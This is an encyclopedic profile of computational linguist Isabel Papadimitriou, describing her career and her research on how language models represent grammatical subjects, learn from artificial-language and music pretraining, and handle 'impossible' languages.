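# Isabel Papadimitriou: career and research on structure in language and vision-language models

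## Education, appointments and collaborators

Isabel Papadimitriou is a computational linguist who studies how language models learn and represent the structure of human language. She has been an assistant professor of linguistics at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver since September 2025, and the department's directory lists her among its tenure-stream faculty.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words in text, either the next word or a word that its trainers have hidden. In a talk at Georgia Tech in November 2023, Papadimitriou used the example "The cat sat on the ____", where a good model assigns a high probability to "mat" (and a low one to, say, "because"). Nobody tells the network which words are nouns or how the sentence is structured, so any grammar it learns has to come from the prediction task. She wants to know what that grammar looks like,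 and whether it can teach linguists anything about people. She uses models because a researcher can control their training and examine their internal workings afterwards. She told the UBC Faculty of Arts, for *Meet the new faculty in Arts 2025-26*, that they are "a testbed for running experiments that are not possible in humans". In the Georgia Tech talk she also stressed how much models differ from people, since they learn under none of the constraints that human learners face and work with long lists of continuous numbers.

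She teaches two courses in UBC's Master of Data Science in Computational Linguistics. According to UBC Linguistics' *MDS Computational Linguistics*, this ten-month degree, joint with computer science and statistics, gives people with a first degree in linguistics or another language subject the technical skills for a career in language technology. UBC Master of Data Science's *Computational Semantics* introduces large language models and the idea that meanings can be positions in a space of numbers. The sequel, *Advanced Computational Semantics*, covers what building such models now requires, including scaling laws (the regularities that relate a model's performance to its size and training data) and the processors that do the computing. The first course ran in the second winter term of 2025–26. Its entry in the university timetable, UBC's *COLX_V 561*, still has an older description centred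 on WordNet and FrameNet, two databases of word meaning that researchers compiled largely by hand.

Papadimitriou has a doctorate in computer science and a post in linguistics, and she works across both fields. On Bluesky, Papadimitriou (2025) wrote that her UBC appointment includes a courtesy affiliation with computer science. The two departments already share a research group, UBC NLP (natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language). She said one of her reasons for going to UBC was the number of computer scientists there with similar interests.

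### Berkeley and Stanford

Papadimitriou earned bachelor's degrees in computer science and history at the University of California, Berkeley. By autumn 2015 she was a teaching assistant there for a course in discrete mathematics and probability. She researched her history thesis in the archives of the League for Democracy in Greece, a London organisation that supported the left in the Greek Civil War. The thesis won the Kirk Underhill Prize. In 2023 she and Cleo Condoravdi presented a poster to the Linguistic Society of America on a use of the Greek verb *eho*, "have", to express modality. That year she also published a study of the influence of English on multilingual models, with Greek as one of its two test languages.

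She then did a doctorate in computer science in Stanford's NLP group, with Dan Jurafsky as her adviser. Around the winter of 2024, her Stanford page described her as a sixth-year student looking for an academic job, so she started the doctorate in about 2018. Two fellowships paid for it, one from the US National Science Foundation's graduate research programme and one from Stanford. In 2023 she won a place at Rising Stars in EECS, a career workshop for young academics in electrical engineering and computer science.

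Her teaching and talks in those years already covered the same mix of fields as her UBC post. She was a teaching assistant for Noah Goodman's seminar on machine translation in 2020 and for Christopher Manning's Stanford course on deep learning for language in 2023, for which she also prepared a lecture on what linguistics and NLP can offer each other. In winter 2024 she assisted with Jurafsky and Manning's course on the history of NLP. She gave a keynote in July 2022 at SIGTYP, a workshop on computational approaches to typology, the study of how the world's languages differ and what they share. In June 2023 she spoke at a workshop on decoding communication in nonhuman species.

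She and Manning also wrote the section on language in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, the 2021 report in which Stanford researchers proposed the name "foundation model" for large models that can serve many purposes. She was one of some fifty researchers behind *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a manual audit of 205 web-crawled text collections that found at least 15 with no usable text. In 2023 she worked with Isaac Caswell and Lisa Wang on BREAD, a benchmark in 360 languages for detecting repetitive boilerplate.

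### Harvard, and the move to Vancouver

On 2 April 2024 the Kempner Institute (2024), Harvard's centre for the study of natural and artificial intelligence, named Papadimitriou as one of five new research fellows. The fellowship lasted up to three years and provided a salary, research money, an office and mentors. Fellows could choose what to work on, though the institute strongly encouraged work across fields.

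Papadimitriou held her Harvard fellowship for at most seventeen months, less than half the time available. On 18 November 2024, less than eight months after the fellowship was announced, she was advertising on Bluesky for doctoral students to join her at UBC, and by September 2025 she had left Harvard. Having a faculty post waiting for much of the fellowship may have made it easier for her to try something new. Her earlier published work dealt mostly with text, apart from some work on music. At Harvard she began working on vision-language models, which place images and text in a shared space.

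When she left, Papadimitriou told the Kempner Institute that her research had two sides. She studies how a model's internal structure encodes things linguists care about, such as which noun is the subject of a sentence. She also disrupts parts of a model's training to find out what it needs to acquire a particular ability, which can't be done with human brains for ethical and practical reasons. She added that she valued how people from so many different fields at the institute were thinking about language models.

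### Who worked on what

Her two main groups of collaborators divide along much the same line, at least until 2024.

The interventions began with Jurafsky. In *Learning Music Helps You Read* (2020) and again in *Injecting structural hints* (2023), he and Papadimitriou trained models on something other than human language, such as music or an artificial language, and then measured how well those models coped with the real thing. In the 2023 paper the measure was perplexity, which recurs through much of her work. Perplexity expresses how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. For a text of $N$ words it is

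$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model assigned to the word that really came next, given the words before it. Suppose a text has only two words to predict, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The geometric mean of the two is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average the model was as uncertain as someone picking blindly among four equally likely words. A model that gave both words a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible. In practice models often predict pieces of words, and two perplexities are directly comparable only when both models faced the same text, cut into the same pieces.

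Two other papers from the Stanford years concern models that handle more than one language. Papadimitriou, Kezia Lopez and Jurafsky wrote *Multilingual BERT has an accent* (2023), the study with the Greek test cases. BERT is a Google model that learns by filling in hidden words. *Oolong* (2023), which she wrote with Zhengxuan Wu and Alex Tamkin, examines which differences between languages make it hard to transfer a model from one to another.

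Papadimitriou's most regular collaborators on the inner workings of language models have been Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who both came to the subject from the scientific study of language. Futrell is an associate professor of language science at the University of California, Irvine, who studies how memory and efficiency shape language, and Mahowald is an assistant professor of linguistics at the University of Texas at Austin, according to the biographical notes in Futrell and Mahowald (2025), *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*. She wrote *Deep Subjecthood* (2021) with them and Ethan Chi, and worked with Futrell and Mahowald again on a 2022 paper about when BERT relies on word order. In her slides for a 2025 seminar, *What can language models teach us about structure in human language?*, she also credits Eli Pugh and Ishan Shah with contributing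 to this line of work.

Both papers depend on embeddings, the lists of numbers, or vectors, that models use to represent words, sentences or images. In a toy model with three numbers per word, "dog" might be (0.8, 0.1, 0.4), "cat" (0.7, 0.2, 0.4) and "Tuesday" (−0.5, 0.9, 0.0), so the two animals are close together and the weekday is far away. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. In models such as BERT, a word's embedding also depends on its sentence, so "cat" has a different embedding in "The dog chases the cat" than in "The cat chases the dog". This interests linguists because the difference might contain the grammar. But nobody assigned a meaning to any single number, so researchers can't interpret an embedding just by reading its numbers.

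A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's embeddings to test whether some property can be read from them. In the seminar slides, Papadimitriou takes "The dog chases the cat" and labels the embedding of "dog", the subject, as 1 and that of "cat", the object, as 0. After training on many such pairs, the probe receives the embedding of a new noun and returns a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0.95 means that the noun looks very much like a subject, and 0.5 means that it looks no more like a subject than an object. If the probe does well on new sentences, the embeddings contain information about who did what to whom. A probe alone cannot show whether the model uses that information.

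*Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) brought the two groups' interests together. Julie Kallini led the work, with Papadimitriou, Futrell, Mahowald and Christopher Potts as co-authors. The team altered English text so that it followed rules no human language has, trained models on it, and compared their perplexities with those of models trained on ordinary English. The work reached a wider public through a feature in Quanta Magazine. When UBC Linguistics announced the feature, it presented the subject as Papadimitriou's research. That is understandable for a department welcoming a new colleague, but it leaves out Kallini's leading role, which a post Papadimitriou shared in January 2025 made clear.

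Most of her main collaborators at Harvard were new. Thomas Fel, who works on explaining what large vision models do, was a Kempner fellow of the same year, and Chloé Huangyuan Su was one of the institute's doctoral fellows (Harvard Gazette, *Kempner Institute announces recipients of 2024 Graduate Fellowships*). Papadimitriou, Fel, Su, Sham Kakade and Stephanie Gil wrote a study of vision-language embeddings that the Conference on Language Modeling chose for an oral presentation in 2025. That year Papadimitriou and Naomi Saphra also contributed to a paper led by Divyansh Singhvi on how language and speech models combine their inputs. Antara Raaghavi Bhattacharya led another, with Papadimitriou, Kathryn Davidson and David Alvarez-Melis, on why models that can do difficult mathematics fail at puzzles about number words in unfamiliar languages.

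## How models represent grammatical subjects and other structure

Subjecthood is the property of being the grammatical subject of a clause rather than its object. A common rule of thumb is that the subject is whoever performs the action. This works for "Isabel broke the glass" but not for "The glass broke", where the glass is the subject but performs no action. In "The perch was jumped on to by the cat", the cat does the jumping but the perch is the subject. The subject of "The fridge ran all day" isn't alive. In the slides for *What can language models teach us about human language?*, Papadimitriou uses these examples to set out two views. In one, subject is a discrete category that a noun either belongs to or doesn't. In the other, subjects cluster around a prototype, roughly a living being that acts on purpose, and some subjects are closer to it than others.

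Embeddings are a good place to look for an answer, because they have room for both a sharp boundary and shades of difference.

### Subjects in 24 languages

Languages also differ in which noun roles they mark the same way. A transitive verb has a subject and an object, as in "The dog chased the lawyer", and listeners need some way to tell the two apart. An intransitive verb has only a subject, as in "The lawyer laughed", so there is no object to confuse it with. Languages that mark roles with case endings therefore usually give the intransitive subject the same ending as either the transitive subject or the object.

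Nominative languages give the intransitive subject the same form as the transitive subject. English pronouns follow this pattern, as in "she chased him" and "she laughed". Ergative languages, such as Basque, give the intransitive subject the same form as the object. An ergative English would have "she chased him" but "her laughed". Hindi and Urdu are split-ergative, following the ergative pattern in only part of their grammar. Linguists call this property of a language its alignment, and a transitive sentence alone doesn't show it.

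In *Deep Subjecthood* (2021), Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues based their experiment on that last fact. They trained probes to distinguish transitive subjects from objects, then applied them to intransitive subjects, which were not in the training data. If a probe classified those nouns as objects, that would suggest the model represented the language's nouns in an ergative way.

The model was multilingual BERT, a version of BERT that covers about a hundred languages. The team drew sentences in 24 of them from treebanks, which are collections of text that linguists have annotated for grammar. For each language they took 1,012 transitive subjects and 1,012 objects, the most available in the Basque treebank. They left out pronouns and set passive subjects aside for a separate test. Each of BERT's twelve layers revises every word's embedding based on the other words. The team trained one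 probe per language on the starting embeddings and one on the output of each layer, 312 in all.

The probes did best in layers 7 to 10, where they exceeded 90% accuracy for most languages. They usually classified intransitive subjects with transitive subjects, though less reliably than they classified transitive subjects correctly. In Basque, Hindi and Urdu, they were noticeably more likely to classify intransitive subjects as objects.

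That drift could simply reflect case endings. A Basque probe could learn to detect the ergative ending, and an intransitive subject, which lacks the ending, would then look like an object. Training a probe on one language and running it on another was a more telling test. At layer 10, such probes still separated subjects from objects with 82.61% accuracy, averaged over all pairs of languages, so the boundary learned in one language largely held in the others. Probes from Basque, Hindi and Urdu were also more likely to class intransitive subjects in *other* languages as objects. Detecting the Basque ending can't explain this result in a language like English, whose nouns don't have that ending. The evidence for alignment is still thin. It comes from one ergative and two split-ergative languages, the effect was only just statistically significant, and intransitive subjects in Finnish and Estonian,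 which are not ergative, also leaned towards the object side when the probe was trained on the same language.

No probe behaved like a fully ergative grammar. Papadimitriou and colleagues attributed this to the training languages, most of which are nominative. In *Multilingual BERT has an accent*, Papadimitriou, Lopez and Jurafsky (2023) found that multilingual BERT favoured English-like sentences more than models trained only on Spanish or only on Greek did. It leaned towards explicit pronouns in Spanish and towards putting the subject before the verb in Greek. They could not tell whether this was due to the dominance of English in the training data or to the quality of the Spanish and Greek data, some of which may be translated text.

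Two studies from 2026 suggest that scarcity is one reason for the missing ergative, but perhaps not the only one. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (2026) found that models had the most trouble with the ergative case, which is rarer in Georgian text than the nominative or dative and has few counterparts in other languages. In *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), though, models learned nominative systems more easily when the subject came first in the clause, and ergative ones when the order was verb, object, subject. If that holds generally, models trained on a perfectly balanced set of languages would still have some bias.

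The probabilities that the 2021 probes returned also varied in ways that a strict subject/object rule wouldn't predict:

| Property of the noun | Effect on the probes |
|---|---|
| Subject of a passive verb | Scores fell between those of subjects and objects |
| Animate rather than inanimate | 16% higher probability of "subject", with role held constant |
| Nominative or ergative case | 15% higher probability of "subject", with role held constant |

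Linguists of the prototype school had proposed these same factors decades earlier. The results fit their view but don't establish it, because a probe can produce gradience by itself. Most transitive subjects in ordinary text are animate, so a classifier trained on such text will use animacy as a clue whether or not the model links animacy to subjecthood. The training set also contained no passive subjects, so their middling scores could just be what a classifier returns for a kind of noun it wasn't trained on.

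### The chef and the onion

English marks subjects mainly by word order, but by 2022 several studies had reported that scrambling the words of a sentence had little effect on models such as BERT. If order mattered so little, the probes might be detecting only which nouns tend to be subjects.

Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, traced BERT's apparent insensitivity to word order to the sentences used to test it. Anyone who hears "chef", "onion" and "chopped", in any order, can guess who chopped what. Most natural sentences can be understood this way, so a test that averages over them will miss whatever word order contributes. The team needed nouns whose meaning suggested a different grammatical role from the one their position indicated.

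They trained probes on 864 subjects and 864 objects in English, using BERT and GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. One probe used the word embeddings before any context had affected them. They counted a noun as prototypical if this probe correctly predicted its role, and as non-prototypical otherwise, as when "onion" is the subject of "chop".

The probes were accurate on prototypical nouns at every layer. On non-prototypical nouns, they were mostly wrong in the early layers and became accurate only after the middle of the network. The low early accuracy follows from the definition, which selects nouns that the word-only probe gets wrong, so the finding is that accuracy rose in later layers. Prototypical nouns are so much more common that the average over all nouns was high at every layer and did not show this rise.

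The words around a noun might still have indicated its role, so the team swapped subjects and objects to make pairs like "The chef chopped the onion" and "The onion chopped the chef". The two sentences differ only in word order, but in the higher layers the probes classed "onion" as an object in the first and as a subject in the second, with high accuracy.

To check whether the probes relied on a cruder cue, such as whether the noun came early or late, the team scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places, which kept early words early. Probes trained and tested on this text did no better than chance on non-prototypical nouns, but they stayed accurate on prototypical ones, where the words alone are enough.

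GPT-2 gave similar results, which is a little surprising because it reads from left to right. Its embedding of a subject can't reflect a verb that comes later, so the information that marked the word as a subject must have come from the words before it. BERT could use the whole sentence.

Papadimitriou concludes that subjecthood in these models is both a grammatical distinction that word order alone can settle and a matter of degree that depends on meaning. The evidence for the role of word order is stronger, because the swapped sentences hold the vocabulary fixed. The evidence that subjecthood is a matter of degree relies on the probabilities from 2021, which have the weakness described above. Both findings are about models that are now old. BERT dates from 2018, and the versions of BERT and GPT-2 in the 2022 study have little more than 100 million adjustable parameters each, while the open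 models in recent studies have billions.

### Readable, but used?

Critics have raised two objections to probes. The older is that a powerful classifier may learn the grammar from surface clues, so its success is weak evidence about what the model represents. Papadimitriou and colleagues answered that their conclusions rest on how probes behave on kinds of noun and languages the probes were not trained on. A probe trained on transitive sentences cannot learn from them how a language treats intransitive subjects.

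The more serious objection is that readable information may go unused. Elazar and colleagues, who introduced a test for this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), remove a property from the embeddings and measure whether the model gets worse at predicting words. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lays the procedure out in four steps:

1. Check that a probe can find the property.
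2. Remove the property and measure the loss in word prediction.
3. Compare that loss with the effect of removing the same amount of random information.
4. Put the property back and see whether performance recovers.

The 2020 experiments showed that syntactic information matters for prediction, but that a high probe score doesn't guarantee that later parts of the network use the information the probe detected. Neither of the two subjecthood studies removed or changed anything inside a model, so they show that subjecthood can be read from a model's representations, but not whether the model uses it.

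Interventions can mislead too. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) describes a model that stores the same syntactic fact twice. If the probe reads one copy while the model uses the other, a researcher who alters the first copy will see no effect and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use syntax. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give reason to take this problem seriously. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, they trained a probe on newer models, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, to separate normal English sentences from damaged ones. The probe worked even with small random subsets of the models' neurons, so the information is spread widely and is hard to remove cleanly.

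Recent experiments nevertheless suggest that models use such representations, at least for related parts of grammar. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) isolated internal features for number, gender and tense in two models with about eight billion parameters each. When they deleted only the features that many languages share, the accuracy of probes for these concepts fell to near chance across languages. The evidence of use comes from editing the features, which changed the models' translations accordingly.

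Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, examined 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. For each phenomenon, they found the 1% of units that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, switched those units off, and tested the model on new sentence pairs. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 when they switched off random units. The drop ranged from 0.76 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.91 in a Gemma model. They also compared 57 languages and found that those with more similar syntax shared more of the units for subject–verb agreement, which is broadly consistent with the 2021 probe results. A model has to identify the subject to make a verb agree with it, so the study bears on subjecthood but doesn't test it directly.

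One experiment in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) examines how the 13-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 tracks who did what to whom. The researchers give the model the text "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which should continue with "actor". They then replace one internal activation with its counterpart from the same text with "linguist" in place of "actor". If the model now outputs "linguist", that activation carried the answer. The swap works at the subject noun in early layers and at the last word of the prompt in late layers, so the information moves from the noun to the position where the model predicts the next word. The actor and the linguist are both subjects, so the swap changes only which person fills that role.

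A direct test would shift the embedding of "onion" along the difference a probe finds between subjects and objects, then check whether the model treats the onion as the one holding the knife. None of these studies does that. Models probably use subjecthood, given how much they rely on agreement, but nobody in this line of work has shown that they use the representation Papadimitriou's probes found.

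### How words combine

Probes are applied to one embedding at a time, but much of grammar lies in how words work together. Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025) measured this with Shapley interactions in *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*. The method comes from game theory, where a Shapley value is a player's fair share of the credit for a team's result. A Shapley interaction is what two players achieve together beyond the sum of their separate contributions.

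Take the phrase "close call", and suppose that a model gives some possible next word a score of 8 when both words are present. With only "close" the score is 2, with only "call" it is 3, and with neither it is 1. The interaction is

$$f(\text{both}) - f(\text{first}) - f(\text{second}) + f(\text{neither}) = 8 - 2 - 3 + 1 = 4.$$

On its own, "close" adds 1 to the baseline and "call" adds 2. If their effects added up, the pair would score 4. It scores 8, and the extra 4 is the interaction. Dividing the interaction by the full score of 8 gives 0.5, a ratio that can be compared between sentences. A real model produces a score for every word in its vocabulary, so the team calculated the interaction for each word and combined the results into one magnitude. They also had to average over different combinations of the other words in the sentence. A sentence of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words)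 has more than a million subsets, so they used a random sample.

The clearest result is that, in both GPT-2 and BERT, words interacted more strongly inside fixed expressions than elsewhere. The effect was stronger for "close call", whose meaning you can't build from its parts, than for "near miss", which means a miss that was near. This suggests that meaning drives the interaction and that how often the words appear together doesn't fully explain it. A speech model showed a similar pattern, with more interaction where a consonant meets a vowel than where two consonants meet, which makes sense because neighbouring consonants change how a vowel sounds.

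The result for syntax is weaker than the paper suggests. The team counted the grammatical links separating two words and tested whether closely linked words interact more, at a given distance apart in the sentence. In GPT-2 they did, and the paper calls the correlation strong, but the reported values are very small, from about −0.05 to −0.09. BERT's correlations were just as small, some positive and some negative. A year earlier, before Papadimitriou joined the project, *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) had reported the opposite, that syntax showed up more clearly in BERT than in GPT-2. The later version used shorter stretches of text and described a different way of approximating the interaction values. Because the finding reversed when these details changed, it needs replication before anyone builds on it.

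### How the vocabulary takes shape

The 2022 study showed how much a word embedding alone reveals about a noun's likely role. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) examined when embeddings acquire this kind of information. It used 153 saved versions of Pythia 12B and 186 of OLMo 7B, two models whose developers had published snapshots from throughout training.

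Papadimitriou and Prince used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that compares two systems with no units in common by comparing the distances within each. For example, a part-of-speech scheme puts "cat" and "dog" at distance 0, because both are nouns, and puts each of them at distance 1 from "of". If the model's embeddings give distances of 0.3 for "cat" and "dog", 0.8 for "cat" and "of", and 0.9 for "dog" and "of", then the two nouns are the closest pair in both systems. A rank correlation measures how similarly the two systems order the distances over thousands of words. They compared the model's embeddings with parts of speech, dictionary tags, verb classes and human ratings of how similar two words are.

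Linguistic structure appeared early in training. In Pythia, agreement with human similarity ratings settled within the first 10,000 of about 142,000 training steps. Agreement with the grammatical schemes peaked at around 15% of training and then fell slightly. The pattern in OLMo was nearly the same, except that its agreement with parts of speech kept rising after the early jump. The embeddings kept changing a good deal in both models. In Pythia, the words that drew closest together late in training were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals.

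Function words such as "the" and "of" settled before words such as "cat", probably because a word's input embedding changes only when the word appears in the current batch of training text, and "the" appears constantly. The embeddings of the hundred most common words lost all trace of their random starting values, while those of rarer words kept some to the end. Common words changed more slowly per appearance, but they settled first because they appeared so much more often. Function words are nearly always frequent, so these data can't show whether their grammatical role also plays a part, as Papadimitriou and Prince acknowledge.

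## Which structures models learn easily, and what that tells linguists

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour some patterns over others before it has seen the data. Linguists have argued for decades about which biases children bring to language. Researchers cannot give a child different biases to see what happens, but they can do something close to this with a model. In a method they call structural injection, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky train a model first on data with one chosen kind of structure, such as an artificial language, and then on human language. They can then compare structures by how well the model does on the human language, and the one that leads to better results is the more useful one to start with.

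### From piano music to Spanish

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020), in *Learning Music Helps You Read*, first tried this on LSTMs, networks that read one word at a time and update a running memory. They trained each LSTM on music, computer code, an artificial language or a human language. Then they froze everything except the word embeddings, which they retrained on Spanish. Embeddings can store information about single words, but the frozen part handles the connections between words, so anything the network had learned about those connections had to come from its first training. They then measured the network's perplexity on new Spanish text.

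| First training | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| Random words, all equally common | 514 |
| Random words, as common as in Spanish | 493 |
| Classical piano music | 256 |
| Artificial language, nested pairs | 171 |
| Artificial language, crossing pairs | 170 |
| Java code | 139 |
| Turkish | 118 |
| English | 85 |
| Spanish | 52 |

The music used only 310 symbols, none related to Spanish, yet pretraining on it nearly halved the perplexity that random words gave. The amount of data can't explain this, because the random text was more than four times as long as the music and ten times as long as the code. Among human languages, those with grammar closer to Spanish generally helped more, even though the researchers had made sure that no two languages shared any words. *Listen and Chant Before You Read (2026)*, a later study of pretraining on music, suggests that a network learns from music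 to track connections over long distances. A theme returning at the end of a piece is a little like a verb agreeing with a distant subject.

The two artificial languages consist of numbers that come in pairs, where the second copy of a number closes the first, like a bracket. A short nested string is

`7 4 4 9 9 7`

and a short crossing string is

`7 4 7 9 4 9`

In the nested language, only the most recently opened pair can close, so each pair sits wholly inside or outside any other. Clauses in English can nest like this, as in "the lawyer that the man that the dog bit hired". In the crossing string, 4 opens inside the pair of 7s and closes outside it. Human languages have crossing links too, as in "Ann and Bob ordered tea and coffee respectively", where the link from Ann to tea crosses the link from Bob to coffee.

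Nesting is the simplest case of recursion, in which a phrase contains another phrase of the same kind. In 2002 Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch proposed that recursion might be the only special feature of the human capacity for language. If so, the nested language should have prepared models for Spanish better than the other language did, but the two worked equally well.

### Nesting against crossing

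Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023), in *Injecting structural hints*, repeated the comparison with transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and nearly all current language models. They trained models of GPT-2's size on a billion tokens of an artificial language, then on Wikipedia in English, Japanese or Basque. They also matched the distances between paired numbers in the two artificial languages. In 2020 those distances had come from different sources, so one language might have helped more simply because its pairs were closer together. For comparison, they added a language of random tokens and one in which every run of ten random tokens appeared twice.

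In all three human languages, perplexity was lowest when models had first been trained on the crossing language. The nested language ranked second, repetition third and random tokens last. Mixing 1% of crossing pairs into the nested language lowered perplexity on the human languages by 5 points on average, and mixing in 10% lowered it by 9.

They also looked at word frequency. In every human language a few words are extremely common and most are rare, roughly as Zipf's law predicts. The word of rank $r$ has a frequency proportional to

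$$\frac{1}{(r+\beta)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha \approx 1,\ \beta \approx 2.7,$$

which makes the most common word about 3.4 times as frequent as the tenth and 28 times as frequent as the hundredth. Random tokens with this distribution prepared a model better than random tokens that were all equally common, although none of them reappeared in the human language. The benefit was small in 2020 (493 against 514). When the 2023 study combined the distribution with nesting or crossing, it helped in some cases and hurt in others.

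The evidence against recursion as the one key bias comes from the crossing language. It has no recursive rule, so if recursion were all a language learner needed, it should have helped no more than simple repetition, but it helped more than the nested language did. Recursion is still a useful bias, since nesting also easily beat repetition, but these learners don't need it. The finding that crossing is better than nesting is less secure. It comes from the 2023 study alone, and nobody knows which part of language crossing helped with, because perplexity combines grammar, meaning and topic in one measure. The experiment didn't test Papadimitriou's plausible suggestion, made in her 2023 talk, that the crossing links prepare a model for reference and discourse, where a pronoun may refer back across several clauses.

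### Impossible languages

An impossible language is an artificial language that humans are thought unable to acquire normally and whose rules appear in no known human language. Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in the *New York Times* in 2023 that large language models "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". Chomsky and others argue that if models learn possible and impossible languages equally well, studying them can't teach us anything about human language. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) noted that these critics had cited only one experiment in support, which used an older kind of network.

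The team trained a new copy of GPT-2 small on each altered version of English. There were three families:

- **Shuffled.** Some languages put the words of every sentence in a new random order. Others used a fixed order for each sentence length, or shuffled only within windows of three, five or ten tokens.
- **Reversed.** The text ran backwards, either throughout or from a randomly placed marker onwards.
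- **Word-counting.** The ending that marks a verb as singular or plural moved to a position a fixed number of words or tokens later.

Throughout training, perplexity was lower on ordinary English than on any of the shuffled languages. It was highest for random shuffling, followed by fixed reorderings of the whole sentence and then shuffling within windows, where smaller windows gave lower perplexity. The reversed languages came much closer to their unreversed control, and the counting languages were closer still to theirs.

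Random shuffling is weak evidence about GPT-2, because any learner would do badly on it. Ten different words have 3,628,800 possible orders, so choosing one at random adds as much as 21.8 bits of unpredictable information. That is about 2.2 bits per word, enough to multiply perplexity by 4.5. Fixed shuffles and reversals are more informative, because anyone who knows the rule can undo them. An ideal predictor would do as well on these languages as on English, so when GPT-2 does worse, the reason is how it learns.

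The counting languages are the most interesting, since they are the least obviously absurd. Take "He cleans his very messy bookshelf". The team first replaced the ending of "cleans" with a separate marker, S for singular or P for plural. In the control language the marker comes straight after the verb:

*He clean S his very messy bookshelf.*

In the impossible version it comes four words later:

*He clean his very messy bookshelf S.*

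With "they" as the subject, the marker would be P. A learner has to remember the subject's number, count four words after the verb and produce the right letter. In another version, the learner counts tokens instead of words. GPT-2 splits "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf", so the marker lands in the middle of the word.

Since the marker is only a small part of each sentence, overall perplexity says little about whether a model has learned the rule. The team therefore measured surprisal at the marker itself:

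$$S(w_i) = -\log_2 p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}).$$

A word that the model gives a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/32 has 5 bits. The marker's surprisal was consistently lowest in the control language. A second test compared the marker's surprisal with that of the next word when the marker was left out. The gap was largest in the control language, which means GPT-2 predicted a marker most strongly there. GPT-2 also learned to count tokens better than words, a preference people are unlikely to share.

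GPT-2 still learned the counting rules, but less well. When the team swapped internal activations between singular and plural sentences, all three models carried the subject's number forward in much the same way. The control model learned to do this sooner, after about 1,500 training steps. The results contradict the claim that models learn possible and impossible languages *equally* well, at least for GPT-2 and English, but they don't show that GPT-2 can't learn impossible languages.

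### The challenge from nine languages

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, applied the same method to nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian. They altered each language in six ways, which gave them 54 pairs of a real language and an impossible one. GPT-2 learned the real language more easily in 28 pairs, about what chance would give (p = 0.892), and most pairs of learning curves almost coincided. Differences between languages were far larger than differences between a language and its altered versions, so GPT-2 still learned altered versions of an easy language more easily than real Russian.

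This is a serious problem for any general claim that models prefer human languages, but it may not overturn the English results, because the set-up differed. Ziv and colleagues split text at spaces instead of into word pieces, used Wikipedia and left out the gradual increase in learning rate at the start of training. They concede that such choices could reverse the result, but argue that a real preference shouldn't depend on them. Their headline figure also gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one. Xiulin Yang and others had reached a conclusion closer to the original one in *Anything Goes?* (2025), also with several languages. Until someone runs the two set-ups side by side, the preference is best regarded as something GPT-2 shows under some conditions.

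Another objection concerns what the English experiment compared. In a 2025 reply in *Computational Linguistics*, Tim Hunter argued that it never set impossible languages against ones whose rules depend on phrases. The control marker comes right after the verb, and a learner needs no idea of a phrase to put it there. A fairer rival to "four words later" would be "after the object". In the bookshelf sentence the two rules happen to give the same result, but they come apart in "He cleans his desk every morning":

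*He clean his desk S every morning.* (after the object)

*He clean his desk every morning S.* (four words later)

Chomsky claims that people find only the first kind of rule natural. The 2024 experiment mainly varied the distance between the verb and its marker, so a preference for short distances could explain the result without any preference for phrases.

### What models can offer linguistics

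Papadimitriou's public statements concern language and interpretability. Her case for using models in linguistics, as she set it out in her 2023 and 2025 talks, goes roughly as follows:

1. Language models are good enough at language to capture much of its subtlety.
2. Nobody built a linguistic theory into them, so the system they arrive at may be one that linguists haven't thought of.
3. Researchers can control and inspect models as they can't people.
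4. Models are also very different from people, so an experiment has to bridge the gap, for instance by giving the model a bias that matters to linguistic theory.
5. Models can therefore serve as testbeds for ideas about language learning, and as what Papadimitriou calls "hypothesis generators".

The conclusion is only that an experiment on a model can suggest what to look for in people. It can't show that people work the same way. Critics would most obviously dispute the fourth premise, because they think the gap between models and people is too wide to bridge. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, call these critics insulationists. The insulationists point out that models may train on thousands of times more text than a child hears, and that predicting language is not the same as explaining it.

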